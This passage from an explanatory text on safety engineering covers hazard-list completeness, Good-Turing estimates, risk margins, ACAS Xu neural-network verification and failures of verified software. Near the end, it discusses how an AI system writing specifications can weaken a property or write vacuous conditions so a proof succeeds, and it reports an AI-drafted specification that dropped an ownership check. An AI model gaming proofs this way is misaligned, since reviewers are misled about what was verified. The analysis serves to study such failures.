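By these estimates, Contractor 1 had found about two thirds of the hazards at the midpoint and Contractor 2 about half. By the end, each had found at least 85 percent. Caseley and colleagues thought 85 or 86 percent might be a reasonable result for the early part of a project.

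The mid-point figures exclude some enhancements that the customer considered and later abandoned. When the auditor included them, the lists gained eight hazards between them, none of which appeared on both. The lists then had 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, which raised the estimated total to 83.6. The lack of overlap among the added hazards may mean that hazard lists are least reliable for the newest parts of a design, though eight hazards are too few to settle it.

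The auditors had to decide which entries meant the same thing. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" clearly matched. But Contractor 1 listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals as three hazards, while Contractor 2 wrote "Human error". If the second auditor had accepted 32 matches instead of 35, the estimated number of hazards that both contractors missed would have risen from 0.9 to 2.25. The number of entries also depends on how closely a team looks. Reunanen and Suokas (1986) describe a boiler plant where a first survey found 13 hazards and a later HAZOP of the pipes and equipment found 41.

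The contractors had also proposed different designs, which explains some of the differences between their lists. A hazard that exists in only one design lengthens one list but can't appear on both, so it raises the estimate. Other differences look more like omissions. For example, only Contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only Contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. When the Ministry chose a winner, it told that contractor about some of its potential omissions.

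Even when both contractors had found a hazard, they often disagreed about how serious it was. They gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards. They were one grade apart on seven, two apart on three, and three apart on two, which one contractor called negligible and the other called catastrophic. Most of these disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But as the 737 MAX shows, a hazard graded too low may get little further analysis, even if everyone agrees that it belongs on the list.

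### Why close agreement can mislead

The estimate is too low when some hazards are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 easy hazards and 50 hard ones, and each of two teams finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each list then contains 50 hazards. On average, the lists share 40.5 easy hazards (0.9 × 0.9 × 50) and half a hard one (0.1 × 0.1 × 50), or 41 in all. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The teams have found 59 different hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had actually missed 41.

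Caseley and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also say the common standard, similar techniques and similar quality of staff add to their confidence in the comparison. These similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that the two teams overlooked the same hazards. Teams with different training and methods would give a customer a better estimate of what is missing.

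Hazards that neither team could conceive of don't change N₁, N₂ or N₁₂, however many there are, so they have no effect on the estimate. If two teams of radar engineers had reviewed the plans for Thule and neither had thought of the moon, their lists could have matched perfectly, and the estimated number of missing hazards would then have been zero.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Once a system is in use or under test, engineers can count how often each kind of event occurs. In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a formula, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. This Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

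Suppose the safety drivers in a fleet of test cars have had to take over 1,000 times. The engineers sort these takeovers into 60 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next takeover will be of a new kind is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent.

To see why this works, imagine that there are 1,001 takeovers and that every order is equally likely. The last takeover is new if none of the other 1,000 is of the same kind. Since each of the 1,001 is equally likely to come last, the chance of this is the share of them that are the only one of their kind. The engineers have seen only 1,000, but the share among those should be almost the same. *Forking* (2026), a paper about overfitting, gives the exact relation. If kind y has probability p(y), then after n observations the chance of something new is, on average,

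Σ p(y) × (1 − p(y))ⁿ = E[K₁] / (n + 1)

The sum runs over all kinds, K₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in n + 1 observations, and E means the average over many samples.

The estimate from any one sample can differ from the true chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance is no higher than the estimate plus a margin of (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n). For 1,000 takeovers and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the engineers can say only that the chance is below about 17 percent. With 100,000 takeovers, the margin would be 1.6 points. The limit applies to a single check at a fixed sample size. Engineers who check after every takeover and stop when they like the answer need a wider margin.

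People who test automated cars want to know whether they have seen every type of traffic situation. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approached this through the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random cards a person must draw to complete a set. They added a hypothetical undiscovered type to a catalogue of known situations, then calculated how many recorded situations a developer would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing every type at least once.

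With 15 known types, the answer was about 3,000 recordings for an undiscovered type that accounts for one situation in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one that accounts for one in 10,000. Hauer and colleagues argue that developers can stop if they have collected more than this without meeting a new type. But someone has to choose how rare a situation the search should be able to find. An even rarer situation may be missing from the recordings and could kill someone.

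*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that there may be a great many rare dangerous situations, and that discovering enough of them may then cost too much. Suppose 10,000 different kinds of dangerous event each occur once in a million trips, so that together they affect 1 percent of trips. After 100,000 trips, a developer will have seen about 950 of the kinds. Even if engineers fix all of those, dangerous events will still affect about 0.9 percent of trips. The Good-Turing estimate would correctly predict this remaining danger, because about 905 kinds would have occurred exactly once, and dividing that by 100,000 trips gives 0.9 percent. But it would not tell the engineers what the remaining 9,050 kinds are.

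The Good-Turing estimate and the coupon model both assume that the observations are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. A hundred thousand summer drives give no information about driving in snow. Hauer and colleagues warn against collecting data on a single straight stretch of highway. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, treat as a separate question whether the recorded scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the conditions the car was designed for. Somebody must first list those aspects, and that list may also be incomplete.

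The estimate also depends on how people define a "kind". If the engineers in the takeover example combine their 12 rare kinds into one called "unusual obstacle", no kind has occurred only once and the estimate drops to zero, though the roads are no safer. The formula treats all unseen kinds alike, as *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* points out in applying it to language, so it can't predict whether the next new event will be a scratched bumper or a death. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a machine-learning system has met too few times to handle reliably, which is useful because seeing something once is rarely enough. But the extended method still requires many observations, and engineers have very few of the worst accidents.

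### Predicted and actual risk

Engineers usually rely on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for rare disasters. They list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities. A sequence missing from the list adds nothing to the total. If accidents turn out to be much more frequent than predicted, missing sequences may be part of the reason.

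Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared predicted and actual risk in several industries. They concluded that the Space Shuttle's actual risk of losing its crew before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was destroyed, was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the predicted level.

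Both risks in this ratio are estimates, not observed accident rates. The "actual" risk comes from a 2011 study in which Teri Hamlin and others used a risk model NASA developed after the 2003 Columbia accident to calculate, in hindsight, the risk of each flight. They put it at 1 in 12 for the first. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of the first 24 flights all returning safely would have been about 12 percent. All 24 did return safely, so the estimate may be right but the flight record doesn't confirm it.

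For the "predicted" risk, Benjamin edited the same model as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not happened, replacing the early probabilities of debris strikes and of a catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors with present-day values. But those values describe a Shuttle that engineers had improved because of the accidents. An assessment in 1985 might have given higher figures for the original design, which would make the ratio smaller. Among the predictions people actually made, one early analysis put the risk at 1 in 35 and another put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Compared with the retrospective figure of 1 in 12, the first was too low by a factor of about three and the second by a factor of 80 or more.

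The ratio also mixes unlisted hazards with listed ones that people underestimated. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on flights before the Challenger accident, so that hazard was known. The factor of five therefore doesn't measure how incomplete the hazard list was.

In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study estimated that a commercial reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the actual rate was originally between four and ten times the prediction.

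Three accidents are a weak basis for such a ratio. If the 1975 estimate had been exactly right, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. A 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. The higher figure of ten also comes from stopping the count soon after an accident, which tends to exaggerate the rate. The study assessed American reactors, while Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

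The causes of the accidents suggest that the assessment was incomplete. Benjamin and colleagues say that the accident at Three Mile Island progressed to a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the 1975 study had not included. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk but acknowledge that others would call it an underappreciated one.

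Rockets provide more data, with 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999. Benjamin and colleagues found that the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets failed about ten times as often as their known risks would explain. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta. Delta's ratio was low because engineers had replaced unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. The failure rates are observed, but Benjamin and colleagues inferred the share due to known risks from each rocket's later record. Some of the later improvement may have come from better technology or manufacturing rather than the discovery of hazards.

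Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks before a system goes into use. For a system with new technology, a tight schedule and management that doesn't put safety first, they suggest a margin of about four times the known risk. If engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000 for such a system, its owners should assume a total risk of 1 in 200. The margin falls to zero only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system and clear signs that the risk has levelled off. The exact multipliers are hard to defend, given how the authors inferred them, but a margin of zero for a new system would be harder to justify because it assumes that engineers have found every hazard and estimated each one correctly.

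### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem "completeness uncertainty". *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines it as uncertainty from contributors to risk that a model does not account for. The document sets out how nuclear companies and NRC staff should deal with it when a company uses a risk assessment to support a regulatory request. It was still the latest revision on the NRC's website in August 2026.

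The guidance distinguishes gaps the analysts know about from gaps they don't. A company may know that its assessment excludes earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. It may also leave out the effects of ageing or poor organisation, because experts don't agree on how to model them. The company can address a known gap by extending the model or by carrying out a bounding analysis, in which it examines the worst credible outcome and tries to show that the effect on total risk is negligible. If the company provides no adequate analysis, the staff will probably reject the request as a risk-informed application.

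A bounding analysis doesn't need a detailed model, but people still have to decide which outcomes are credible. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. The team at Optima Belle relied on a wrong decomposition temperature, so a worst case they regarded as credible would not have included the explosion.

No analysis can put a bound on gaps that nobody knows about, so for these the guidance relies on other protections, such as safety margins. At the waterworks, the target of 1 milligram of chlorine per litre is a fifth of the guideline value. If a fault tripled the dose, the water would still be within the guideline, whether or not anyone had listed the fault's cause. But the margin protects only against dangers that act through the dose, so it would not help if a driver unloaded acid into the bleach tank.

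The guidance also calls for monitoring, feedback and corrective action once a change is in place. The NRC's staff check whether the company would detect a decline in performance soon enough. Monitoring can reveal a hazard that nobody listed, but only if the hazard first affects something the plant measures and leaves time to respond. The chlorine sensor could reveal an overdose from an unexpected cause. But the waterworks would need a gas detector near the tank to warn people about the acid, and it would probably install one only if somebody had already thought of that hazard.

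## Turning a hazard into a property that can be checked

Hazard lists usually describe each hazard in a phrase, such as "two aircraft too close together". Turning that phrase into a property that can be checked requires decisions about distances, speeds and behaviour, and each decision can leave dangerous situations outside the proof. These decisions are easy to see in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because researchers built an experimental version from neural networks and spent years trying to verify it.

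ACAS Xu is one of the ACAS X systems, which engineers designed to replace the equipment that now tells airline pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), the designers gave a collision a large penalty and each alert a small one, because pilots lose trust in a system that alerts too often. A computer then worked backward from the moment of collision to find the advice with the lowest penalty for every situation, and stored the results in a table.

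An early table for ACAS Xu took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Each of the 45 takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network is for a particular combination of previous advice and seconds remaining before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

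### What counts as too close

The first decision is how close two aircraft must come for the encounter to count as unsafe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, so a pass at 510 feet counts as safe. They also measured the distance only once a second. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so a near-collision could begin and end between two measurements. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

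The next decision is which range of inputs to check. Bak and Tran took theirs from the networks' training data, which covered distances up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Beyond ten nautical miles the system always outputs "clear of conflict", so a proof about the networks alone would not show whether the system starts to turn the aircraft early enough.

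Someone must also decide how the intruder may behave. The designers of ACAS X assumed that it accelerates at random. Bak and Tran assumed that it flies straight at a constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the aircraft follows every instruction immediately. Because real intruders do sometimes fly straight, a collision under these ideal conditions shows that the system is unsafe, but a proof of safety would not cover an intruder that turns. Allowing every possible behaviour would make the property false for every design, because a fast intruder that deliberately chases a slower aircraft can hit it whatever the system advises.

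The property can describe either one answer from one network or a whole flight. A single answer is much easier to check because it needs no model of how aircraft move. For a whole flight, the verifier has to follow the system as it gives new advice every second, with each answer affecting where the aircraft is when the system gives the next one.

### A property of one answer

In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked single answers from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers had already tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not cover every input. The researchers built a solver, also called Reluplex, that searches a range of inputs for one that breaks a property and reports when none exists. They wrote ten properties. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft,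 "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score.

To write this as a formula, let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and v_own and v_int the two speeds in feet per second. Let s be the score for each piece of advice, with COC for "clear of conflict" and WL, WR, SL and SR for the weak and strong turns. Then for every input with

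1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

the network must satisfy

min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR) < s_COC.

In the formal property, "directly ahead" means an angle of at most 3.4 degrees to either side. "Moving towards the aircraft" means a heading within about 2.4 degrees of the exact opposite, and two minimum speeds. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks the researchers checked, in just under eight hours altogether.

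The proof shows that none of these networks outputs "clear of conflict" for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range. It doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. They approach at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet within about 0.9 seconds. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if the two are at the same height, a near-collision is already unavoidable. Of the 42 networks, 32 cover situations where the aircraft have five seconds or more before they lose vertical separation. Those aircraft will pass at different heights, but the property still requires a turn.

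The third property therefore tests whether the networks do what their designers expected in an easily recognised situation. This is still useful, because a network that outputs "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is dead ahead would probably contain other mistakes. But "always advise a turn when a collision is close" is not obviously the right rule. Sydney Katz and colleagues give a simplified example in which the best policy issues no advice in the last moments before a collision, because no manoeuvre can prevent it and alerts carry a penalty.

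People also had to decide what a failed proof meant. The second property, that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The eighth property, about keeping to a weak left turn or ending it when the vertical separation is large, failed on the one network they tested. They blamed the network, which disagreed with the original table, and planned to retrain it. In both cases the solver produced an input that broke the property, and the researchers needed their own understanding of the system to decide whether the property or the network was wrong.

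### The whole flight

Bak and Tran started from near-collisions and worked backward. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which divided all the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, ran the networks to see whether their advice would have led from there to the near-collision, and kept stepping back in the same way. If these steps reached a point more than ten miles from the intruder, a flight that began outside the system's range could end in a near-collision.

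The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks, without the rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, a fast intruder was approaching a slow aircraft from behind. The slow aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turned it back into that path.

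The second encounter also raises the question of which requirement to choose. Developers usually judge these systems by how much they reduce the total number of near-collisions in simulation. A system could do very well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, and whether that is acceptable is a judgment about risk.

Random testing found some of the unsafe encounters but missed the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same height, and each batch averaged about 17 near-collisions. In all of those, the aircraft with the system was flying at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft began at different heights, there was only about one near-collision in every 14 batches.

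Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded version of the system never allows a near-collision at the one-second measurements if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original networks, and it covers less than a fifth of the original range of speeds. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a near-collision at 964.

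The proofs from 2017 and the collisions from 2022 are consistent. The third property applies only when the intruder is ahead and flying towards the aircraft, so it doesn't cover an intruder coming from behind. Even in a head-on encounter, the networks can satisfy the property by advising a turn in the last second, when it's too late. In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, the property is part of the specification S, the movement of the aircraft belongs to the domain assumptions W, and the requirement R is that the aircraft never come too close to each other. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the networks satisfy part of S, but Bak and Tran showed that R was false even under generous assumptions in W, so the networks' other advice must sometimes be wrong or come too late. Katz and colleagues had suggested checking next whether following the advice avoids collisions.

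Both results concern an early research prototype and are little evidence about the systems that regulators have accepted, which use tables. In 2025, Sydney Katz and colleagues still treated compression by neural networks as a subject of research. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses two open-source relatives of the prototype as its test case and describes them as proofs of concept.

### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

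Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools and still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem.

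The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's output from the limits on the previous layer. If the final limits are too loose to settle the property, it divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Tools have become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first ACAS Xu property. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems and allowed 116 seconds for each.

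An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million, and the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Besides being large, language models are transformers, a type of network whose calculations are harder to bound. One set of problems in the competition uses transformers that classify small images. These have at most 76,000 parameters because the team that proposed them used fewer layers to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

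Some of the competition's problems concern more than a network's individual outputs. In one, the task is to check whether a neural network can keep a simulated quadrotor drone stable, which depends on how the drone moves over time. To make this manageable, the proposers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore relies on the approximation being good enough.

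### Why researchers so often check local robustness

Many of the competition's other problems concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't alter the output. Reluplex tested this too. A network is locally robust at an input x, for changes up to δ, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. In the verification problems for image-classifying transformers, each input is a colour image of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and each number may move up or down by one. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, and a successful proof shows that the network gives all of them the same label.

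This property matters because an attacker can sometimes make a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. But the property is also unusually easy to write down. The researcher needs only an image, a label and a value for δ, and doesn't have to define what a cat or a stop sign is. A short program can produce one such property for every image in a collection. The inputs form a simple box, which suits the verification tools, and if a proof takes too long, the researcher can choose a smaller δ.

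Local robustness does not guarantee that the label is right, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. A useful network also cannot be robust everywhere, because the label has to change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. A collision-avoidance system must likewise switch from left to right at some position of the intruder. Guy Katz and colleagues recognised that people would need to set the acceptable δ separately for different inputs.

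*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, observes that machine-learning researchers often equate safety with robustness to changes in the input, and that many of their methods address narrow and artificial threats. In computer vision, for example, researchers often limit how much each pixel can change, while the real threats are rain, fog or alterations to the scene. Fog can greatly change almost every pixel without changing the picture's meaning.

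Practical limits also influence which properties people choose, since researchers who want results have a reason to choose narrow ones. The seventh ACAS Xu property, that the system never orders a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, covered every distance and direction in the system's range. Reluplex timed out on the only network tested for this property, although it had proved the narrower third property on 42 networks.

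The file format had a similar effect. Until 2026 the competition's specification language could not describe several uses of the same network, which a whole flight involves. Ladner and colleagues report that teams worked around the language's limits by building parts of their specifications into the networks. A team working on power grids did this because the language had no sines or cosines. A new version released in 2026 removes many of these restrictions, so the format should matter less.

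### Properties that depend on meaning

Honesty is much harder to write as a formula. Suppose a company wants to prove that its sales chatbot never deceives customers, and the chatbot writes "This offer ends tonight." The sentence is honest if the offer does end tonight and deceptive if the company renews it every morning, so no property of the text alone distinguishes the two cases. A specification would have to include facts about the offer, and for deception in the ordinary sense it would also need a definition of what the chatbot believes. Manipulation is even harder to specify, because the same true sentence can manipulate one reader and inform another. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form.

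In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove limits on the actions an AI agent can take through a software framework. They state that the method does not cover truthfulness or non-deception.

One response is to specify how the whole system should behave instead of specifying the difficult component. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that recognises people. They proposed requiring instead that the car, while moving, keep a minimum distance from every object. Bak and Tran did much the same for aircraft, using a distance of 500 feet. This approach works well where the harm has a physical measure, but a misleading answer has no such measure.

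Another response is to use a second network to evaluate the meaning of the first network's output. In an example from the 2026 competition, one network draws a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Someone could try the same with honesty, using a network trained to recognise deceptive statements. The proof would then show that the second network never flags the first network's statements as deceptive, but people would still have to find out by other means how often the second network is wrong.

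Despite these difficulties, it is still reasonable to verify robustness, because researchers have to begin with properties they can state, and misclassified road signs can kill people. But a developer may call a system "verified" without saying which properties were checked, and the properties nobody can formalise may then get less attention than they deserve.

### When AI writes the code and the proof

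Large language models can now write programs together with formal specifications and proofs. Some researchers therefore propose that people stop reading the code and review only the specification, which is shorter. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, gives the example of reviewing a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code. If a small, trusted program checks the proof, it doesn't matter how the AI system found it. But the reviewer then has to notice anything the specification leaves out.

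In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) tried this approach on a program that transfers money between bank accounts. The central property was that a transfer never changes the total money in the bank. The proof is short, because a transfer of f lowers one balance by f and raises another by f, and −f + f = 0. Farchi then had an AI system translate the rules for making and scheduling transfers into Z, a formal notation.

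In the Z version, the AI system left out the original specification's requirement that the account paying the money belong to the user named as the payer, which allowed a transfer out of somebody else's account. The proof still succeeded because such a transfer doesn't change the total. Farchi found the omission by reading the Z version and restored the requirement.

The corrected version has another gap because it doesn't require the two accounts to be different. If someone transfers 50 pounds from an account to itself, the specification requires the new balance to be both 50 lower and 50 higher, which no program can satisfy. A program that calculated both new balances from the old one and saved the higher one last would create 50 pounds. The proof doesn't reveal the problem because it treats the two accounts as different.

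It's easy to make a proof succeed by weakening the property. A program that moves the right amount between the right accounts preserves the total balance, but so does one that pays the wrong person or does nothing. If an AI system can't prove that the transfer is correct, it may be able to finish the task by proving only that the total is preserved. That proof will be valid, and the only sign of the weaker property will be a missing line in the specification.

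A property can also become so weak that any network satisfies it. Suppose someone copying the third ACAS Xu property drops a zero, so that the condition on distance reads 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 180. No distance satisfies this. The solver searches for an input that meets the conditions and breaks the property, finds none, and reports that the property holds. It would report the same for a network that always outputs "clear of conflict". Logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*. Hickey warns that an AI system could produce one by writing contradictory conditions, and proposes automatic checks, such as proving that at least one input meets the conditions.

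These two papers provide little evidence about how faithfully AI-drafted specifications express what people meant. Farchi's is a single case study, as he says, and can't show how often AI systems leave out conditions or how often reviewers notice. Hickey estimates that his approach would cut the human effort of review by more than 90 percent, but hasn't measured it. He also designed an experiment to test whether a different kind of logic makes specifications easier for people to read, but had not run it when he described it. He did measure cost on five software components, and found that having the AI system specify and verify its own code cost up to 2.9 times as much as having it write the code alone.

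Farchi was well placed to catch the missing condition because the specification he started from already included who owned each account. Someone who had only asked for a program to transfer money would have had nothing to compare the AI system's specification with, and would have had to think of the missing ownership rule themselves.

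## Verified software that failed outside its checked properties

Farchi's bank transfers were an exercise, but other verified programs have reached users or faced testers who tried hard to break them. Some failed because a property was missing or wrong, an assumption was false, or the checker or supporting software had a fault.

### lean-zip: a sound theorem, a crash and an overflow

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had the AI system Claude use it to rewrite zlib, a library that a great many programs include to compress and restore data. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that Claude wrote the Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved theorems about it,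 all with minimal human guidance.

The main theorem about the new program, lean-zip, is that compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. For every compression level and every x of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes (about one gigabyte),

decompress(compress(x, level)) = x

De Moura says the size limit has no deeper purpose. Claude chose a limit that was enough to complete the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a version that Lean (2026) published by June, the caller sets the limit.

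The theorem is strong, because a single wrong bit in the restored data would contradict it. But a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so the evidence that lean-zip produces zlib's format has to come from elsewhere, such as zlib's tests. The theorem also covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip has compressed, and a program that opens files from the internet will receive many that lean-zip didn't produce.

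*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post by the blogger kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might have given up early if it had known the code was verified. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of malformed inputs. It ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the program for about 19 hours and added 48 handmade files based on past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code. Such faults, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved, can often be exploited by attackers to take control of a computer.

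The agent did find two other faults. The first was in the archive reader, the part that opens ZIP files. Nobody had written any theorems about this part. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The missing property is easy to write down: the reader never requests more memory for compressed data than the file could contain. The ordinary unzip program makes this check.

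The second fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit integer returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far larger. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote about it.

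bumbledraven (2026) posted the article to the forum Hacker News under the title *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, and several commenters called the title misleading. Nobody had found data that failed to survive the round trip, so neither bug refuted a proof. The kernel was not at fault either. The article itself acknowledged that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

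The commenters were right about the theorem, but users run the whole program, including the archive reader and the runtime. Another commenter thought the round-trip property was so satisfying that people might consider the program proven and forget to ask how decompression handles input that the compressor didn't produce.

The number of fuzzing runs also makes the evidence for the theorem look stronger than it is, because the agent was looking for crashes and memory faults, which the round-trip theorem does not cover. The archive reader's own code had no memory faults either, even though no theorems had been proved about it. The absence of memory faults is probably due largely to the rules that Lean applies to every program, which is also Claude's explanation.

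If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here would be one memory fault in 35 million inputs. But these trials were not independent, because fuzzers build new inputs from old ones. An attacker would also need to find only one bad input.

### Missing properties: Wi-Fi keys and processor timing

A phone joining a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this handshake, part of the WPA2 standard, keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic.

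The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, and it numbers each packet it encrypts. It must never use the same number twice with the same key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third, and the phone reinstalls the key and restarts its numbering. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The repeated numbers matter because WPA2 encrypts a packet p by combining it, bit by bit, with a stream of bits k that depends on the key and the number. The result is c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. If two packets use the same k, then

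c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

When a device encrypts two packets with the same key and number, an attacker who can guess the contents of one can work out the other without learning the key. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack did not contradict the proof, since the key stayed secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. The proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it could not cover whether the device reuses a number with the same key. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a broader formal analysis that covered key installation and proved that the corrected protocol prevents such attacks.

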